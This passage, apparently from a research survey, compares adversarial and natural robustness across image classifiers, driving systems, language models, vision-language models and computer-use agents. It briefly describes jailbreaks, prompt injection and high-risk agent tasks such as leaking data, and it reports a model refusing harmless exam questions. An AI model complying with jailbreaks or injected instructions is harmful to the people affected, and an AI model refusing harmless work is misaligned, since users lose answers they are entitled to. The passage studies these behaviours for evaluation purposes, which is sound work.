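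Li and colleagues also found a way to estimate robust accuracy on new data without labels. They measured how often two models gave the same answer on attacked images. This rate on ordinary images predicted the rate on shifted ones, with an R² of 0.99 for a new collection of CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.95 for impulse noise.

### Attacks that the model did not train against

OODRobustBench also includes six unfamiliar attacks on ordinary test images. One uses a larger budget in the norm the model trained with, and another uses a different norm. PPGD and LPA limit the change to the image under LPIPS, the neural-network measure of visual difference. ReColor changes the colors, and StAdv moves the pixels slightly.

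These attacks lowered robust accuracy by an average of 18 points in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, 42 in the ℓ2 group and 22 on ImageNet. Robustness to the familiar attack predicted robustness to larger budgets and other norms fairly well, with an R² above 0.7, but for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models it barely predicted robustness to LPA or StAdv.

Recoloring and warping resemble natural changes more than ordinary pixel attacks do, so the results are also relevant to natural robustness. A model can withstand every small change in pixel values and still fail when an attacker warps the image slightly. Engstrom and colleagues had already shown with rotations that tests based on pixel norms can miss this kind of failure.

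A few training methods did much better than the trend. One model ranked 70th on the familiar attack but third overall, because it averaged 46.2% on the six unfamiliar attacks, compared with 35.8% for the model that led on the familiar attack. Such a result could be real progress or a sign of masked gradients, and attacks designed for that model would help to tell which.

### Measuring how often a change causes an error

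A worst-case test treats an image as a failure whether one allowed change in a million causes an error or half of them do. Probabilistic robustness separates these cases. For an image x with correct label y, it is

PR(x) = the probability that the model still answers y after a random change δ

The tester chooses the distribution of δ. For example, δ might change each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and +ε. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) relates a similar probability to adversarial robustness, which depends only on whether that probability is below one.

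Suppose a model classifies four clean images correctly, with PR values of 100%, 99.5%, 96% and 84.5%. Four ways of scoring it give very different results:

| Score | Images that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average PR | Each counts in proportion to its PR | 95% |
| At most 5% of changes may cause an error | Three | 75% |
| At most 1% may cause an error | Two | 50% |
| No change may cause an error | One | 25% |

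The middle two rows use the rule of Robey and colleagues, with ρ set to 0.05 and 0.01. The last row is the worst-case score, assuming that the random changes can reach every part of the attacker's budget. A tester estimates PR from a limited sample, so an estimate of 100% doesn't prove that there are no errors.

### Adversarial training on a probabilistic test

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on both probabilistic and adversarial robustness, using 229 models trained with 13 methods, ten network designs and seven datasets. Some of the methods aim at probabilistic robustness directly. The simplest of these adds random noise to each training image. Another, CVaR, from Robey and colleagues, draws several random changes and concentrates on the ones with the highest loss.

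The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The PR columns average over random changes of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller limit is close to the usual attack budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR, up to 0.03 | PR, up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
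| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example in the largest region of errors. This should reduce the share of perturbations that cause errors.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that separate methods for improving it may have little practical value. The reverse doesn't hold, since training on random changes left almost no accuracy under strong attacks. CVaR did better under PGD with 20 steps, keeping 33.5% accuracy, but the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced this to zero. Masked gradients would explain such a large gap.

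The claim that adversarial training gives better results depends on how PRBench treats images that the model misclassifies before any change. PRBench counts them as errors in robust accuracy but leaves them out of the PR average. Adversarially trained models misclassify more unchanged images, so this omission favors them in the comparison. In the four-image example, adding a fifth image that the model always misclassifies would lower the average over all images from 95% to 76%, but PRBench would still report 95%.

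Multiplying PR by clean accuracy corrects for this by counting those images as wrong:

| Training | Correct on all test images, up to 0.03 | Correct on all test images, up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 82.4% |

For small random changes, ordinary training now does better than adversarial training by 9 points. Adversarial training does better only against larger changes, and even there a network trained on Gaussian noise can match it, reaching 79.6% in the last column, level with PGD training, with a clean accuracy of 93.3%. PGD training is clearly better when the test itself uses strong Gaussian noise, by 76.7% to 65.8%.

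Zhang and colleagues leave out the images a model already gets wrong, arguing that it shouldn't get credit for sticking to a wrong answer. That is reasonable, but it supports scoring those images as zero rather than leaving them out. PRBench's measure is useful for judging how stable a model's correct answers are, but it is a poor guide to which model will make the fewest mistakes in noise.

Adversarial training has other drawbacks. PGD's average PR for small changes was 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images, while the gap for uniform noise training was 4.8 points. One pass through the training data took 30 seconds with PGD, 3 with uniform noise, 61 with CVaR and 160 with AT-PR.

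### A scale from average to worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two extremes with a continuous scale. Instead of counting errors, they combine the model's loss over all the allowed changes to an image:

score(q) = [ the average over δ of L(x + δ)^q ]^(1/q)

When q = 1, the score is the average loss under random changes. Raising q gives the highest losses more weight, and as q approaches infinity, the score approaches the worst-case loss.

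For example, suppose that one model has a loss of 0.1 on 99% of the changes and 5 on the remaining 1%, while another has a loss of 0.4 on all of them. Lower scores are better:

| q | Rare large losses | The same loss everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Infinity | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The first model is better on average, but the second is already better at q = 2. Measuring only the two extremes would show that the ranking changes, but not that it changes by q = 2.

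Simple random sampling gives poor estimates when q is large, because rare changes dominate the score. In the example, a sample of 50 random changes has a 61% chance of missing the large loss, which would give an estimate of 0.1 for every q. Rice and colleagues therefore draw a chain of samples that increasingly favors harmful changes. They raise a number t from 0 to q in small steps, and at each step choose a change with probability proportional to L(x + δ)^t times its original probability. At t = 0 this is ordinary random sampling, and as t grows it becomes more like an attack. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the chain.

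Rice and colleagues got much better estimates with this method than with random sampling. They found a clear trade-off between performance at different points on the scale across ordinary networks, networks trained with data augmentation and adversarially trained networks.

Robey and colleagues object that the scale takes too much computation to use in training, and that no particular q has a clear practical meaning. The second objection seems right, because a developer can decide to tolerate errors on 1% of random changes but would struggle to justify a q of 10 over 20. The scale is more useful for comparing models across many values of q, much as a robustness curve compares them across attack budgets.

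### Photographs chosen because a model failed

Testers can also look for worst cases by searching unaltered natural images for ones that cause errors. ImageNet-A, for example, contains about 7,500 photographs, from 200 ImageNet classes, that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The set was selected from a larger pool of labeled photographs downloaded from Flickr and other sites.

This selection puts a sharp bend in the plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet-A accuracy is close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes) for models less accurate than a ResNet-50. For more accurate models, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit a separate line on each side of the bend.

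A strong network that loses 2 points of ordinary accuracy could therefore be expected to lose 16 or more on ImageNet-A, while a weak network has almost no accuracy there to lose. This helps explain why Li and colleagues' straight line fits ImageNet-A badly, and why the dataset affected the ARES-Bench averages so much.

The rapid progress above the bend also suggests that ImageNet-A is hard mainly for models like the one used to build it. Taori and colleagues compare it with Swag, a language test whose creators had removed questions that existing models could answer easily. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

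ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so testing other models on it is like trying an attack made for one network on others. AutoAttack instead searches for new errors in each model it tests. A model that does well on ImageNet-A may misclassify just as many natural photographs as a ResNet-50, but different ones.

### Viewpoints found by an attack

ImageNet-V uses an attack to choose the camera angles for its pictures. The attacker can move the camera but can't edit the pixels, so a camera could in principle record every picture.

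Such changes in viewpoint usually exceed a small pixel budget, so there is no obvious reason to expect adversarial training to help with them. In ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V about as much as on ObjectNet, where photographers followed random instructions about camera angle.

The kind of change therefore seems to matter more here than whether someone chose it to fool a model. But ImageNet-V is a fixed set of pictures, and a new search against each model would probably find viewpoints that cause more errors.

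### The hardest of several video frames

With video, a tester can search for each model's worst frame separately, as in an ordinary attack, but in the test by Shankar and colleagues the tester has to check at most 21 frames.

Taori and colleagues used this test to measure effective robustness, using accuracy on the chosen central frames instead of clean accuracy. The table gives averages for the adversarially trained models, with relative robustness calculated for ResNet-50 networks.

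| Dataset | Videos | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

Adversarially trained models did better on the worst frames than other models with the same accuracy on the central frames. But they were less accurate on the central frames than ordinary networks. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, this loss far outweighed the gain, so the ordinary network still classified more of the worst frames correctly. On YTBB-Robust, the two effects nearly canceled out.

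Among the synthetic tests, accuracy under norm-limited attacks had the highest correlation with effective robustness on these video tests. That makes sense because the difference between neighboring frames is the natural change most like a small adversarial perturbation. The frames look almost the same to a person, and the score depends on the frame the model handles worst.

EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a very large network, avoided the trade-off. It was highly accurate, and its effective robustness was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. Its developers used self-training, in which a network labels new images that then serve as training data, and drew the new images from a collection of 300 million. One such model isn't enough to tell whether the self-training, the extra images or the size of the network made the difference.

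### Weather, broken cameras and attacks in driving

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested self-driving systems that combine images from six cameras into an overhead map of the car's surroundings. It used seven natural disturbances (fog, snow, brightness, darkness, noise, a failed camera and lost frames) and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner), each at three severities.

RESBev tests a defense that predicts the current map features from the previous moment's features and the car's own movement. The defense then corrects this prediction with the current camera images, relying on them less when they seem badly damaged. Because the repair happens after the system has combined the camera images, the same method can work for snow, a dead camera or an attack.

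In a preliminary experiment with noisy images, Zhuo and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true vehicle positions as a share of the total area the two cover. The overlap was 15.5% when the system used only the current frame, 22.3% with the better of two methods that blend past and current features, and 30.1% when it predicted positions from past features alone. Blending seems to carry noise from the current frame into the result. But a prediction from the past can't include a car that has just appeared, so the full method still uses current camera images.

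Zhuo and colleagues report better robustness to both natural disturbances and attacks. This is encouraging because most training methods for image classifiers improve only one of the two. But the three attacks are standard, and earlier defenses often withstood standard attacks before an adaptive attack broke them. An attacker who knew about the prediction step could try to corrupt several frames in a row, so that each bad map would make the next prediction worse. The test also applies each disturbance separately, so it doesn't measure how well an attack works in fog.

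## Language models, vision-language models and agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but researchers also test models that read and write text, answer questions about pictures or operate a computer. Adversarial and natural robustness mean something different for these models than for image classifiers, and many of the adversarial tests don't measure accuracy.

### Altered text

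Text can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel value can. The smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and even that can change the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". Testers therefore have no close equivalent of an ℓ∞ budget for text. They usually limit the share of characters or words that change, and some ask people to check the edited text.

The natural changes listed in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) are typing errors, altered phrasing, incomplete data and text from other regions, groups or platforms. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also counts unfamiliar subjects, styles and languages as shifts. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines a language model's robustness as its ability to give accurate and relevant answers when its input contains such changes. Robustness is usually scored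 by accuracy, as it is for images.

Some adversarial tests use accuracy too. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced AdvGLUE, which applies 14 attacks to the GLUE collection of language tasks and uses crowd workers to check the altered examples. Jiang and colleagues also describe ANLI, for which people wrote examples over several rounds, looking for ones that fooled a model. Both datasets are fixed, so a newer model faces attacks made for older ones, much as it does on ImageNet-A.

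Natural and adversarial changes are harder to tell apart in text than in images. Most typos are accidents, but attackers also use them. *EVALOOOP* (2025), a paper on programming tests, calls three standard rewrites of coding tasks "adversarial attacks". The rewrites change letter case, reformat the text or add wordy explanations. They are not tuned to a particular model, so they resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions more than a PGD attack.

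### Being right and refusing

Another large group of adversarial tests checks whether a model can be made to produce forbidden output. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer anyway. These tests usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden content.

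An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the model gets the answer wrong. A jailbreak succeeds when the model does what the prompt asks, which a more capable model may do better. A low success rate can also have several causes, as these invented models show:

| Model | Accuracy on questions with typos | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, refuses only harmful requests | 90% | 5% |
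| Capable, rarely refuses anything | 90% | 80% |
| Too weak to follow complicated prompts | 40% | 5% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% |

The last model has the best attack score but is useless. The first and third have the same attack score, although the first refuses harmful requests and the third fails to carry them out. As with image classifiers, the correlation between the two columns depends on which models a researcher includes.

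*Safetywashing* (2024) found a difference of this kind among real models when it correlated their safety test scores with their general capabilities. AdvGLUE scores tracked capability about as closely as scores on the original GLUE tasks did, and the two correlations for ANLI were 0.75 and 0.82. For HarmBench, which measures how often models resist requests for harmful output, seven of the eight correlations were negative, from −0.19 to −0.75, and the other was 0.07. More capable models tended to do better on altered wording but no better, and often worse, at resisting harmful requests. Developers can train capable models to refuse more reliably, so the HarmBench result may not hold for newer models.

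*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two similar tests of refusal, rank models almost identically, though part of the agreement may come from shared prompts.

Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rates together. In the invented example, these three measures would distinguish a model that refuses sensibly from one that refuses everything.

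### The same language models under both kinds of test

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test the same language models for both natural and adversarial robustness. One exception is *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, all small by current standards, on 300 Wikipedia passages.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's loss on a passage is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token, so the loss is high when these probabilities are low. For the adversarial test, the researchers picked random positions in each passage. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens and chose the one that raised the loss the most. As a control, they put random tokens at the same positions.

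| Model | 5% of tokens, chosen by attack | 5%, random | 30%, chosen by attack | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

At 5%, the six models rank in the same order on both tests. At 30%, the rank correlation between the tests is −0.37 across all six models and +0.4 among the GPT-2 models alone. Six models are too few for these figures to be reliable. The two model families also tokenize text differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. The agreement at 5% may only reflect general ability, since larger models also tend to predict ordinary text better.

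The attack did more damage than the random changes in every case, but the difference was moderate. GPT-2's loss on unaltered passages was 3.92. Random tokens at 5% of positions added 0.89, and tokens chosen by the attack added 1.46. A stronger attack would also choose the positions, so this comparison probably understates what an attacker could do. The loss is also a poor measure of mistakes, because it probably includes the improbability of the inserted tokens, which would raise it even if the model's predictions for the other tokens did not get worse.

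Typos in 5% of characters raised GPT-2's loss to 5.91, more than the attack on 5% of tokens did. But the typos changed much more of the text, because when 5% of characters are wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain a typo.

### Being right every time

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 text and image questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that might change the names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

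The strictest score estimates how often a model would be right on 16 tries in a row, four for each question in a family. If c of the six recorded answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. This is 1 if all six are correct, 5/15 = 1/3 if five are correct, and 1/15 if four are. A family's score is the product for its four questions. A model that gives one wrong answer out of 24 is therefore 96% accurate on that family, but its score is only 33%.

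| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest score. Most of the drop comes from adding the variants rather than from repeating a question. Unrelated questions would cause a similar drop, so it doesn't show that the variants are especially confusing. Gemini 4 Neon is right on all four tries at one question 95.6% of the time, so it would score about 0.956⁴ = 83.5% on four unrelated questions of the same difficulty, slightly below its actual score of 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues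 also found that, in the other leading models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing a close variant. A correct answer to one version is therefore weak evidence that the model will get the next version right.

Like probabilistic robustness, this score lies between the average and the worst case, because it allows no errors but covers only a sample of tries. Nobody searched for wording that would fool the model being tested, and 16 of the 18 tested models came out after data collection ended. But the researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a panel had failed it. This selection resembles that of ImageNet-A and probably makes failures more common than on ordinary easy questions.

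Refusals also count as errors on the exam. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its runs, although the questions are harmless, and these refusals lowered its strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A model that refuses too readily could therefore do worse on this exam but better on a jailbreak test.

### Corrupted pictures

Misreading intact images caused about 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 such models on 849 multiple-choice questions, using 19 types of corruption at five severities.

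Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, but the models' probabilities for each option often got worse. For example, suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.90 on one question and 0.30 on another, where a wrong option has a higher probability. After corruption, the correct options have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, each now the highest for its question. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 100%, while the average probability of the correct answer has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40.

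Sui and colleagues chose their questions from a pool of 4,000, partly based on how much corruption changed the answers of three small models. Unstable answers are therefore likely to be more common in their test than in ordinary use.

### What adversarial fine-tuning costs

CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. It converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, called features, so that an image and a matching text have similar features. To classify a photograph, it picks the label whose features are most similar to the photograph's. Larger models such as LLaVA connect CLIP's image encoder, the part that processes images, to a language model that can answer questions.

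Adversarial training from scratch would take too much computation for such models, so researchers usually fine-tune the finished encoder on attacked images. A method called TeCoA uses class labels for this. FARE doesn't need labels. It trains the new encoder F to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the original encoder F₀ gives the clean image, by minimizing

‖F₀(x) − F(x + δ)‖²

In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined this with a second goal, keeping the features of an attacked image closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption. They call the method DAFT. They trained all the methods on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and tested them on 11 other datasets with ℓ∞ attacks.

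| Image encoder | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-R | Under attack, 2/255 | Under attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 51.1% | 26.9% | 16.5% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 72.6% | 37.7% | 21.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 69.7% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

FARE lost the least ordinary accuracy, but its 18-point drop is still about twice the average that Bunzel found for adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Adversarial fine-tuning also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R, whereas in ARES-Bench adversarial training usually improved accuracy on drawings and other renditions. This is probably because CLIP had already learned to recognize renditions from the web, and fine-tuning on a much smaller set of photographs weakened that ability.

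Replacing LLaVA's original encoder with DAFT's also lowered its average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, from 55.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in pictures, fell from 45.3% to 25.2%. Accuracy rose only on VizWiz, from 38.8% to 42.4%, and the other fine-tuned encoders produced similar gains there. VizWiz consists of photographs taken by blind people, and many of the photographs are blurred, so this may be another case of adversarial training helping with blur.

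Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found a similar loss of ordinary accuracy on 16 datasets. The average fell from 69.8% to 49.6% with TeCoA and to 56.2% with FARE. With their own method, R-Adapt+, it fell only to 67.0%. R-Adapt+ leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged, but blurs the input slightly and mixes a fixed pattern into the output of the first attention layer.

Their scores under attack look too high. FARE lost only 3.4 points at a budget of 4/255, but it lost 36.7 at the same budget in experiments by Wang and colleagues. The two groups used different training images and test sets, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. R-Adapt+ also scored lower under ordinary PGD (53.5%) than under Auto-PGD (57.2%), which is normally the stronger attack. On one dataset, blurring the input alone seemed to raise accuracy under attack from 0% to 57.5%. Earlier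 defenses that filtered the input looked similarly good until someone designed an attack for them. Ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so the evidence about how these defenses affect it is more reliable than the evidence about robustness.

### Misleading labels and unusual scenes

A sticker with the word "dog" on a picture of a cat can make CLIP answer "dog". The attacker in such typographic attacks means to mislead but usually doesn't tailor the word to a particular model. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) used these attacks in an audit of 22 vision-language models, including six CLIP models fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA.

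The adversarially fine-tuned models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the tests. They correctly classified 34.2% of ImageNet-A's difficult photographs and 31.6% of a set of photographs with misleading labels attached to the objects. Unsurprisingly, adversarial fine-tuning didn't help with the labels, since a label changes pixels by far more than the perturbations allowed in training. SigLIP2, a newer family of models also trained on images and text, had the best results overall.

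Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can make natural weaknesses worse, and note that the models had comparable accuracy on ImageNet. But ImageNet is a poor control, because developers usually fine-tune FARE and TeCoA models on it. These models' accuracy on other kinds of pictures may have fallen much more, which could explain part of the reported weakness.

The audit also included pictures generated from descriptions of animals in odd scenes, such as dogs wearing clothes and stretching in fog. The researchers evolved the descriptions over eight generations to find ones whose pictures a classifier would get wrong. Ordinary CLIP then classified only 38% of the pictures correctly. Fog is a natural change, but an attack chose these foggy scenes, as one chose the viewpoints in ImageNet-V.

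### Agents that use a computer

An agent carries out a task over many steps, so something can go wrong partway through and affect every later step. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, define corruption robustness for computer-use agents as average success in a disturbed environment:

corruption robustness = the average of R(x, C) over tasks x and corruptions C

Here R runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the computer ends up in the state the task required. The paper contrasts corruption robustness with adversarial robustness as defined in RiOSWorld, an earlier benchmark, where it concerns whether an agent will carry out high-risk tasks such as breaking the law or leaking private data. Those tasks are different, and the environment is undisturbed. An agent that did nothing would behave safely on the high-risk tasks but have a corruption robustness of zero.

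Other agent benchmarks test adversarial robustness in a sense closer to the original. Some test prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the agent reads, and one alters the screenshots the agent sees.

AgentHijack applies nine corruptions to each of 369 desktop tasks, producing 3,321 corrupted tasks. Five corruptions affect what the agent sees (pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles and overlapping windows). Two interrupt its work (accidental clicks and minimized windows), and two are faults in the environment (a lost network connection and a login check). The table gives success rates for some of the agents tested.

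| Agent | No disturbance | Pop-ups | Changed resolution | Login check | Average of all nine corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% | 18.1% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| AgentHijack-Agent | 27.8% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 22.3% |

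The published average for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is 18.7%, but that figure includes the undisturbed tasks. The drop varies greatly between corruptions. Stray marks lowered the agent's score by less than one point, while pop-ups lowered it by 14. The agent sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was in full view, and after an accidental click it tended to follow whatever had opened instead of returning to the task.

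These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and they failed most tasks even without a disturbance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4.2% is only about 16 tasks, so small differences between the weaker agents mean little.

AgentHijack-Agent is the researchers' improved version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They trained it further in disturbed environments and added a second model that describes changes on the screen and checks for faults before the task begins. Success with pop-ups doubled, but the 128 training tasks came from the benchmark itself, so the agent had practiced on the kinds of disturbance in the test. When the second model finds a fault such as a login check, it can also request a reset of the environment. This is sensible, but the gain on login checks may come from removing the disturbance rather than handling it.

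Sun and colleagues report no adversarial scores for these agents, so their results can't show whether an agent that copes with ordinary pop-ups is also harder to manipulate. A tester could find out by giving the same agents each task twice, once with a harmless advertisement in the pop-up and once with an attacker's instructions, and recording whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the attacker's instructions.
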